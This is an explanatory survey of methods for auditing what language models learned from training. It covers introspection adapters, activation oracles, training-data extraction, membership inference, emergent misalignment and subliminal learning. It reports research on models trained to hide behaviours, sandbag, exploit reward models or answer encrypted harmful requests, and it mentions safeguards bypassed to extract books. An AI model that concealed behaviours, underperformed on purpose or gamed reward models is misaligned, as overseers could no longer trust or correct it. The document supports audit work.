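To make the pairs, Shenoy and colleagues held back a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage and used the adapter to generate descriptions of those models. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 10 against the truth. The researchers paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with descriptions that scored at least 2 points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. The standard DPO loss for a pair is

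−log σ( β [ (log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)) − (log p(y⁻) − log p₀(y⁻)) ] )

y⁺ is the better description and y⁻ is the worse one. p is a description's probability under the current adapter, and p₀ is its probability under the adapter from the first stage. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in p, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start, p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training raises log p(y⁺) by 1 and lowers log p(y⁻) by 1, the loss falls to 0.31. Shenoy and colleagues found that this stage substantially improved the reports, and they think it works by suppressing invented behaviours.

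Their main test was AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. The models learned these behaviours from either sample conversations or synthetic documents, and were then trained not to admit to them when questioned. An investigating agent chats with each model, uses whatever tool the researchers are testing, and makes ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

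The agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the introspection adapter, a modest lead over the next-best method, which reached 53 per cent. The best earlier white-box method, meaning one that examines a model's internals, reached 44 per cent. When Shenoy and colleagues used the adapter without the agent, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

Under the grader's instructions, a description can count as correct even if it names only the general category of a behaviour. For example, "I have issues with response length" is accepted for a model that gives very long answers, and "I sandbag on math problems" is accepted for one that underperforms on number theory (sandbagging is deliberate underperformance).

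### Behaviours without matching examples

An accurate report of a behaviour may reveal little about the training data behind it. In another test, Shenoy and colleagues finetuned nine models to answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted harmful answers. They used 20,000 harmless examples to teach each cipher, then 317 harmful ones. The models behaved normally in plain English.

A separate language model used the adapter's answers to list five likely behaviours for each model. In 57.8 per cent of attempts, the list included a willingness to answer harmful requests, and it did so at least once for seven of the nine models. But the adapter's answers didn't mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that its name appeared only in users' messages, which the finetuning hadn't taught the models to produce. An investigator would have learned what the model did, but not to look for encrypted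 training text.

They also tested the Llama model with 52 concealed biases that Kocher and colleagues had examined with Diff Mining. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. Diff Mining had found clues to a similar share, but only as single tokens, while the model's answers with the adapter stated the biases outright.

One of the 16 was a behaviour the model's creators hadn't trained directly. The model picked it up by generalising from the others, so there may be no training examples that show it. The adapter also never produced the objective connecting the biases, which was to exploit reward models' preferences, so an investigator might find a dozen odd habits without realising they had a common source.

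### False reports

Introspection adapters often make models report behaviours they don't have. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that the UK AI Security Institute had helped build for a game in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to detect them. With the adapter, 33.0 per cent of the two models' answers reported some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar AuditBench models that didn't sandbag.

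A single claim of this kind is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator initially thinks one model in ten is sandbagging. If a model makes a claim that is about 2.1 times as common among sandbaggers as among other models, the probability that it is sandbagging rises to only 19 per cent. Comparing how often models make the claim over many answers is more informative, but it requires suitable models for comparison. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama models as controls, and warn that the sandbagging models may have shared some unrelated feature with the adapter's training models.

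The false details came from the adapter's own training. A typical answer was that the model would get questions on current events wrong unless the prompt included a password. The adapter's training set included this form of sandbagging, but the two test models sandbagged in a different way. When the researchers added the adapter to the original Llama model, which had no implanted behaviour, many of its reports also described behaviours from the training set.

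The choice of models used to train the adapter can also make it miss real behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless personas, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful.

Behaviours already in the base model are also harder to bring out. For each of two AuditBench behaviours, the researchers trained a new adapter on a version of a model that already had the behaviour. These adapters reported the behaviour 8 and 10 per cent of the time, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the behaviour was added only after the adapter's training. Neither model had ever reported the behaviour under ordinary questioning, so even the lower rates show some success. But an investigator who uses a company's chat model as the base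 will probably miss more of what the company taught it than of what later finetuning added.

It is unclear whether any of this is introspection in a strict sense. Adding a single fixed vector to one layer of Qwen3-14B made correct reports 2.38 times as common as they were without an adapter. A vector that simple can't contain descriptions of many different behaviours, so it probably made information already in the model easier to express. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

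### Changes that nobody intended

The models in these tests had all learned a behaviour that researchers had chosen and could write down. Ordinary finetuning can also have side effects, such as making a customer-support model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In August 2026, Yoshida and colleagues tested whether adapters could report such changes in 213 finetuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that people had posted on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The models' training tasks weren't necessarily related to safety.

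Since nobody had recorded the side effects, Yoshida and colleagues had to measure them. They gave each finetuned model and its base model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. The difference between the two models' average scores in a category determined the correct answer, which ranged from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier". They trained adapters on nine of the categories and kept some models and four categories for testing.

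They also changed the adapter's design. In the usual design, a layer of the model with both adapters computes

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W₀x is the output of the base weights, and Δh is what the finetuning contributes. The matrices B and A belong to the introspection adapter, which receives only x at that layer. The new design, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter, computes

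h = W₀x + B[A₁ LN(W₀x) ; A₂ LN(Δh)]

LN rescales each vector to a standard size, and the semicolon joins the two results into one list. The adapter now receives the finetuning's contribution as a separate input. This is easy when the developer published the finetuning as an adapter, because the model already computes Δh separately.

The table shows how often each method correctly chose between safer, riskier and unchanged in the hardest test, which used new models and new categories.

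| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Most common answer in training | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter did worse than always giving the most common answer. The new one did better by 8 points on Qwen but by less than 1 on Gemma. In an easier test with familiar models and new categories, the classifier scored higher on average than either adapter. The researchers accept that these results don't show a clear practical advantage for adapters when the answer is only a label.

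Unlike a classifier, an adapter can also put the change into words. Yoshida and colleagues had the models write longer reports and compared each one with ten reference reports. A language model had written the reference reports after reading both models' answers to the harmful requests. Both kinds of adapter did much better than direct questioning in every test, and the new design did best.

Here a correct report describes a side effect of training that may be unrelated to the subject of the data. If finetuning on ordinary customer-support dialogue made a model more willing to help with fraud, the report "riskier on fraud" would be correct but would reveal little about the data.

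### Asking a second model about the activations

Unlike introspection adapters, which alter the suspect model before anyone questions it, activation oracles leave it unchanged. An activation oracle is a second language model that takes the suspect model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by adding an adapter to copies of the base model.

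The investigator runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer. The prompt for the oracle contains a question, such as "What is the secret word?", and a placeholder token for each recorded vector. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each vector v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the method adds (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9).

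Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three tasks. The oracle had to answer questions about instructions that had shaped the model's personality, answer yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment was positive), and predict the words before or after a passage from the model's activations on that passage. All the activations came from the base model, so the training included none from finetuned models.

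Even so, the oracles could recover some of what finetuned models had learned. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that gave bad advice, the researchers gave the oracle the activation difference and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent that saw the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the grade for naming the field of the advice. It scored about the same with the Activation Difference Lens.

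Another test measured whether oracles could recover facts from the finetuning documents. The researchers invented 100 people, gave each a favourite food, a home country and four other attributes, and finetuned models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They recorded the models' activations on a prompt that gave only the person's name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle about her favourite food. The oracles for open-weight models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained oracle. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time.

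The finetuned models themselves answered correctly over 80 per cent of the time when the researchers asked them openly, so an oracle seems most useful when a model conceals what it learned. An oracle also can't distinguish between the 500 documents about Maria Silva, since they all contain the same facts.

### Unreliable oracles

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their oracles often guessed wrong and didn't express uncertainty. In March 2026, Jakkli and colleagues published a more detailed critique. In June, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues published *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which aimed to fix two of the problems raised in that critique: invented details and answers too vague to be wrong.

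The critique also described text inversion, in which an oracle works out from the activations what text the suspect model was reading, then answers from that text alone. If the prompt was about cakes, the oracle could answer "baking" without detecting anything about the model's training. The test with invented people avoids this problem, because a name doesn't reveal anyone's favourite food. Activation differences also help, because much of the text's contribution cancels out. An investigator could check other answers by giving the oracle the base model's activations on the same prompt. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the finetuning.

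Bauer and colleagues traced much of the vagueness to the training questions, many of which the oracle probably couldn't answer from the activations. They replaced those questions with ones about a model's reasoning. Another language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half. The oracle had to answer it using the activations on the first half.

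Bauer and colleagues also supplied activations from five layers instead of one, used text the model had written, and gave the activations more weight. Together, these changes raised the oracle's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. They say the new oracles still frequently invent details.

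Jakkli and colleagues reported near-chance performance on tasks such as detecting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, but this criticism turned out to be partly mistaken. Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle usually answered "No" whatever the truth, which gave an accuracy of 50 per cent. But the score it gave to "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a randomly chosen sycophantic case than for a randomly chosen normal one 83 per cent of the time. An investigator with access to the oracle's logits should therefore compare these relative scores across cases instead of reading single answers.

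Repeated sampling helps with open questions. In the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then sampled ten answers per case and kept only cases where at least eight agreed. Only 19.4 per cent of cases remained, but 94.3 per cent of their answers were right. In 1,000 cases, this would give about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong.

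Agreement between samples doesn't protect against an error that the oracle makes consistently. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) found one that arises in training. They finetuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on the activations of each version. These oracles found their own model's word only 35 per cent of the time, while oracles trained on a model with a different word found it 71 per cent of the time. An oracle trained on the base model found it 94 per cent of the time.

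These figures are for models that gave hints and were finetuned only on the game. When the models had also learned to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller. Each oracle's blind spot was still its own training word when a model was hiding two words at once. Oracles trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and those trained on "moon" did the reverse.

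The missing word was still present inside the oracle. A simple classifier could identify it from the oracle's internal activations far more often than chance, and switching off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable in its answers. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle had learned not to express it. The reason may be that the word influenced every activation in the oracle's training, so it never helped distinguish one correct answer from another.

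The same reason could explain why introspection adapters were worse at reporting behaviours that the model had throughout the adapters' training. In both cases, it is safer to train the tool on the base model and its other descendants, not on the suspect model. That isn't possible for a behaviour that the base model already has.

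## Recovering and recognising training text from outputs

An investigator can sometimes recover training text from a model, because language models memorise part of their training data and will write some of it out word for word. Reports of what the model learned, whether from the model itself or from an activation oracle, don't include that text. An investigator who already suspects a particular text can also test whether it was in the training data. Recovering and testing text both rely mainly on the model's outputs and their probabilities, so neither requires its weights.

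### Extracting memorised text

To extract training text, an investigator has the model generate a large amount of text and then works out which parts are copied from the training data. Identifying the copies is harder than generating the text, because a new sentence can look just like a memorised one.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried to recover training text from GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose training text had not been released. They generated 600,000 samples and looked for those with unusually low perplexity, meaning that the model could easily predict them. Low perplexity alone was a poor guide to memorisation, because GPT-2 also gave high probabilities to repetitive text such as "I love you. I love you." Of the samples generated without a prompt, they inspected 100 of those with the lowest perplexity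 and found that GPT-2 had memorised only 9.

Comparing the model's perplexity with how much a file-compression program could shrink the same text worked better. Repetitive text compresses well, so if a passage compresses badly and the model still predicts it easily, the model has probably memorised it. Of 100 samples selected this way from outputs prompted with a few words of web text, 67 were copies of training text.

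Carlini and colleagues searched the web for 1,800 possibly memorised GPT-2 outputs from all their experimental settings, and OpenAI compared the same outputs with the training data. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them, including news headlines, error logs, software licences and private individuals' contact details. Some of the 604 had appeared in only one training document.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the check in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, also appeared in the training data. They had found no coincidental overlaps longer than 25 tokens in newly written news articles, and doubled that length to be safe. In nine models with public training data, 0.16 to 1.4 per cent of generated tokens belonged to such copies.

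They also extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200. Ordinary prompts had produced almost none, so a routine test would have suggested that the model had memorised very little.

### Checking a match when the training data is closed

OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues combined four public datasets into a 9-terabyte stand-in. If 50 tokens of output appear in such a corpus, memorisation is a much better explanation than coincidence. If they don't appear, that is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the stand-in lacks much of the real data. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, compared with 70 in the stand-in. The other 344 may have been new text, or training text that they couldn't find online.

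A match identifies a passage but not the document the model learned it from. A software licence appears on thousands of web pages, and any number of them may have contributed to the model's copy.

For longer texts, an exact match is too strict a standard, since a model may reproduce a whole chapter with a wrong word here and there. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, devised a looser test that still excludes coincidence. They attempted to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They supplied only a short piece of each book's opening, typically a sentence or two, so the models couldn't have copied the rest from the prompt. They then compared the output with the book in two passes:

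1. They joined matching runs of words if no more than 2 words separated them, then discarded anything shorter than 20 words.
2. They joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to 10 words, then discarded anything shorter than 100 words.

Suppose an output matches a book in runs of 45, 30 and 40 words, with one wrong word between the first two runs and five between the last two. The first pass joins the first two runs into one of 75 words. The second pass joins that run to the 40-word run, giving a passage of 115 matching words, which is long enough to count. The 75 words alone would not have counted.

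Near-verbatim recall is the share of a book's words that appear in such passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it was 95.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent with Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent with GPT-4.1. The settings differed, so these figures are not a ranking of the models. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards.

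Most attempts on other books recovered 10 per cent or less. Unless they recovered nearly all of a book, Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data, not the whole book. This limit is sensible because a famous passage can reach the training data through quotations.

Failing to extract a text from a model doesn't show that it was absent from the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to extract Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from one of Meta's Llama models. The book was in the training data, but prompts of various lengths produced nothing close to its text.

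A model may not reproduce a memorised passage when an investigator asks for it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5 per cent correctly, although it had already written all of them in response to other prompts.

### Recovering finetuning data

The passages from ChatGPT probably came from its pretraining, because a sibling model, which OpenAI had likely finetuned on different data, could complete 75 per cent of the same 1,000 passages. But an investigator trying to explain a behaviour is often more interested in later stages of training, when developers teach a model how to respond to users.

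*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to target those stages. Chat models receive conversations with special markers around each turn, and developers usually introduce these markers after pretraining. When the researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn, it wrote a user's question, often followed by an answer. They collected a million such samples. OLMo 2's developers had published its training data, so the researchers could search 939,000 finetuning examples for the closest match to each sample.

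The researchers measured closeness with an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector representing its meaning. One sample was a multiple-choice arithmetic question. A finetuning example had the same question and worked solution, but four of the five answer options were different. The embedding score was 0.986 out of a maximum of 1, while a standard measure of matching characters gave 0.699. The researchers set their threshold for memorisation at 0.95 and estimate that character matching would have missed at least nine tenths of the memorised data.

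A high embedding score is good evidence of what the training data was like, but weaker evidence that the model saw a particular example. School arithmetic follows standard patterns, so a model that had never seen this dataset might still write some questions that closely match it.

Barbero and colleagues also recovered some exact training questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers and doesn't directly train it to reproduce the questions. For some questions, the probability of the exact wording rose from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵ in the trained model.

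The extracted text worked well as a substitute for the real data. Barbero and colleagues finetuned the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 filtered samples of it and compared the result with a version finetuned on the real data. The two models performed similarly on most of the eight benchmarks. The largest gap was on an instruction-following test, where the model trained on extracted text scored 0.50 and the other scored 0.66.

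Some finetuning examples had a near-perfect match among the million samples, while others had nothing close. The model was more likely to reproduce examples that had several versions in the dataset or resembled text from earlier in training. An investigator who treats the output as a random sample of the finetuning data would therefore overestimate how common such examples were.

All these checks required the published training set. If a developer has released only the weights, an investigator can generate the same kind of list but can't tell directly which items came from the training data. The method is also harder to use on commercial services, because they add the turn markers themselves.

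### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference takes a given text and tests whether the model trained on it. A model usually has a lower loss on text that it trained on, but loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A nursery rhyme may have a lower loss than a technical report even if only the report was in the training data. The test therefore has to compare the model's loss on the text with the loss we would expect if the model had not trained on it.

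The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, does this with reference models. The investigator trains many models with the same design as the target on random subsets of similar data, so that some of them see the text x and the others don't. The score is

Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in training) / p(ℓ | x not in training)

Here ℓ is the target model's loss on x, and each p is the probability density of that loss among the reference models of that kind. A score of 1 means the loss is not evidence either way. Suppose the losses average 2.9 for reference models trained on the text and 3.0 for those that weren't, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.85, the score is e¹, so that loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the text was in the training data as if it wasn't.

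In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA on a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They report the AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing.

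| Target model (parameters) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

These models trained under realistic conditions, with a single pass over an amount of data suited to each model's size. One training step on one text among millions hardly changes the model's loss on that text, so the two distributions in the ratio are almost the same. Web text also contains many near-copies, and a model may predict an unseen text well because it trained on a near-copy of it.

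The results were unstable as well as weak. For many training texts, LiRA's chance of identifying them was close to one half, and changing the random seed, which sets the order of the data, could reverse the prediction. LiRA did better on longer texts and on texts the model saw late in training.

Repeating training data strengthens the signal. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over its data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. This suggests that finetuning data should be easier to recognise than pretraining data, since developers often repeat it. An investigator who has the base model can also use it as a reference that was not trained on the finetuning data, as the membership baseline in the WARP experiments did.

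For pretraining data, an outside investigator will usually do worse than these figures. LiRA requires reference models that match the target's design and training data, and few people could pretrain even one for a modern commercial system. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting.

### Why early results looked better

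Earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models with tests that needed much less computation. According to Hayes and colleagues, many of these results came from a flaw in the benchmarks. Researchers without the training data had sorted texts by date, assuming that texts from before a model's training cut-off were in the data and using texts from after it as non-members.

Old and new texts differ in many ways unrelated to the model. New articles mention recent events, products and years, so a program that looked only for dates could score well without consulting the model. When other researchers drew both groups from the same source, the tests often did barely better than guessing.

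An investigator can easily repeat this mistake. If a model predicts a newspaper's articles from 2023 better than those from 2026, the reason may be that the model's training data included other sources about the events of 2023.

### The base rate

The usefulness of a positive result also depends on what share of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose a test detects 5 per cent of training texts and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of other texts. If an investigator runs it on 100,000 candidates, of which 100 were in the training data, it will flag about 5 training texts and about 999 others.

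| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 99,900 |
| Positive results | 5 | 999 |

Only 5 of the 1,004 positives, or about 0.5 per cent, are correct. On a benchmark where half the texts are training data, 83 per cent of the same test's positives would be correct, because there are far fewer non-training texts to wrongly flag for each training text.

The same correction applies to LiRA. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one of their models were training texts. Half of the texts in their pool were training texts, so a place in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds that a text was one by about 2.5. If only one candidate in 1,000 had been a training text, the same factor would make a positive result correct about 0.25 per cent of the time.

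For a positive result to be right half the time at that base rate, the detection rate must be about 1,000 times the false alarm rate. A test that detects 5 per cent of training texts could then wrongly flag only about 0.005 per cent of other texts. Long verbatim matches easily meet this standard, because a model that had never seen a book would almost never produce 100 consecutive words of it by chance. Extraction can therefore convince even a sceptic that a text was in the training data, but a membership score for a single text is rarely strong enough evidence to do so.

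### Testing whole datasets

Because single texts give a weak signal, researchers in recent tests combine the scores of many texts to decide whether a model trained on a dataset (*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, 2025).

The gain comes from averaging over many texts. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.553, as for Hayes and colleagues' largest model, and its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for training texts and other texts. The average training text then scores only about 0.19 standard deviations higher than the average text from outside the training data. This difference is too small to detect with one text from each group. With 1,000 texts from the suspected dataset and 1,000 comparison texts, the standard error of the difference is √(2/1,000), or about 0.045 standard deviations. The expected difference is therefore more than four standard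 errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 tests.

The investigator needs comparison texts that were definitely not in the training data but are otherwise like the suspected ones. A publisher could use articles it wrote in the same period but never released. If the comparison texts are newer or differ in style, averaging over more texts makes the result more misleading, because even a tiny difference in style then looks conclusive.

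The test also loses power if the developer used only part of the dataset. If a tenth of the suspected texts were in the training data, the average difference shrinks to about 0.019 standard deviations, and the investigator needs 100 times as many texts for the same confidence. A positive result shows that the model trained on some of the dataset, but doesn't identify which texts.

### Inferring proportions

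A developer's dataset may also have properties that no single text contains, such as the share of women among patients in a medical dataset. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tried to infer such properties from models they had finetuned on medical conversations. They report that two methods succeeded on several pretrained models.

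One of the methods prompts the finetuned model to generate many texts and measures the property in them. The labelling can be automated, as in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), a follow-up that used GPT-4o to decide whether each text described a female patient, a male patient, both, or neither clearly. If 620 of 1,000 generated conversations are about women, the estimate is 62 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

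That margin covers only random sampling error. The model may also write about women more or less often than its finetuning data did, because of its pretraining or the wording of the prompt. The other method can correct for this with shadow models, which the investigator finetunes on data with known proportions. The investigator records how often certain words appear in the shadow models' outputs, learns how those frequencies relate to the known proportions, and uses that relationship to estimate the proportion in the suspect model's data. This method requires data similar to the developer's, as WARP's trained readout did.

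The tokenizer provides another clue about pretraining data. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and most developers build theirs with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Developers often publish the ordered list of merges, even when they keep the model's weights private. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate what kinds of text the tokenizer's training data contained.

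Suppose the letters "th" occur 30 times per 1,000 characters in English prose and 5 times in computer code, while a double space occurs 5 times in prose and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the double space first, it must have been at least as common as "th" in the mixture. With c as the share of code, this means

5(1 − c) + 40c ≥ 30(1 − c) + 5c

so c is at least 0.42. Each later merge adds more inequalities, and together they can confine the proportions to a narrow range.

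The method recovered the proportions precisely for tokenizers with known mixtures. For released tokenizers, it estimated 39 per cent non-English text for GPT-4o, 47 per cent for Mistral Nemo, and about 60 per cent code for GPT-3.5 and Claude. These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Developers sometimes reuse an old tokenizer or build a new one from a special sample, so a model may have trained on a much smaller share of code than its tokenizer did.

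A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's can show up in the weights. A string that was common in the tokenizer's data has its own token. If the developer removed the text containing that string before training the model, the token's embedding stays close to its starting value, apart from general effects such as weight decay. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Someone with the weights can search for such barely trained tokens and guess what sort of text the developer filtered out. But these tokens don't prove that the developer removed anything, because the tokenizer's data may have come from a different source.

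### The document in Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss recovered a document that Anthropic had used to shape the character of its newly released model, Claude Opus 4.5. He had been asking the model for its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, he became suspicious when the model produced fragments of a supposed section called "soul_overview".

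Earlier Claude models had often invented parts of their system prompts, so Weiss first had to rule out that this text was invented too. He reports, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that he regenerated the response ten times and the only difference was a missing parenthesis. A model that invents a long text usually produces a different version each time. Such consistency suggests that the text is stored in the model or present in its prompt, but doesn't show which, or whether every detail is accurate. Weiss concluded that the document had come from training. The text he recovered was about 14,000 tokens long, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025).

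Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. Her statement doesn't establish that every line of the recovered text is accurate.

Anthropic published an official version in January 2026 under the name "constitution". Willison (2026) reports that it is more than 35,000 tokens long, two and a half times as long as the recovered text. Either Anthropic had expanded the document in the meantime or Weiss had recovered less than half of it, so the published version is an imperfect check on the recovered text.

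### Why recovered text may not be the cause

The Claude document is unusually good evidence about where a behaviour came from, because the developer confirmed both the text and its purpose. It tells Claude to regard itself as a "genuinely novel entity", so an investigator who sees Claude describe itself that way has an obvious candidate for the cause. But if Anthropic also trained Claude on conversations that displayed the same character, leaving the document out might have made little difference.

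In most cases, the link between memorised text and behaviour is much weaker. Models memorise text partly because it appears many times in the training data. GPT-2 could recite the whole MIT software licence, but the licence is an unlikely cause of a false medical claim or an insult. A search that starts from text the model can recite will tend to find common text, whether or not that text influenced the behaviour.

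Text can also influence a model without being extractable. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly placed in its top 1,000, all of which had measurably changed the model's loss. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50. Even the easiest text would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

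## Checking whether a suspected cause is the real one

A model's behaviour often comes from training text on the same subject, and investigators tend to suspect this. If a model gives reckless medical advice, they look for reckless medical advice in the data. The model that gave false tips on baking cakes had trained on documents about baking cakes. But training on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others, and a model can pick up a preference that appears nowhere in its training text.

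### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows finetuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues, who named it in 2025, finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes repeating this experiment and extending it to wrong advice in eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field, the researchers generated 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The wrong advice caused a similar degree of misalignment whatever the field, and more than the insecure code did. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious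 ones.

An investigator who sees this kind of misbehaviour therefore learns little about which field the data covered. If the eight fields seemed equally likely beforehand, they still seem about equally likely afterwards. The true source may also be hard to guess. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used four datasets that can make models more "evil" or more sycophantic, as graded by another model. One contained school mathematics problems with mistakes in the solutions.

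A model's activations can reveal the subject of its finetuning data even when its misbehaviour doesn't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues examined a Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. The tokens they decoded from the activation difference included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and their agent correctly concluded that the finetuning data was about speculative investing.

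### Preferences passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data with no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated one of their experiments as follows:

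1. They gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continued sequences of random numbers, producing 30,000 answers.
3. A filter removed anything that wasn't a list of numbers in the requested format, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They finetuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those answers.
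5. They finetuned a control student on numbers from the original model without the system prompt, then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The model chose cats in 3.1 per cent of its answers before training, and in 91.1 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats. The control student chose them in 2.9 per cent, so training on numbers alone didn't cause the preference. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment with politicians, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control.

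A teacher model with a preference for pandas often wrote numbers such as 123 and 678, but so did the control model, so someone reading the numbers would be unlikely to notice a difference. A classifier trained to distinguish their sequences reached an AUC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that no specific number causes the preference. This may be too strong, because finetuning uses thousands of answers, and a difference too small to detect in one answer can be clear over 10,000, as in membership tests on whole datasets.

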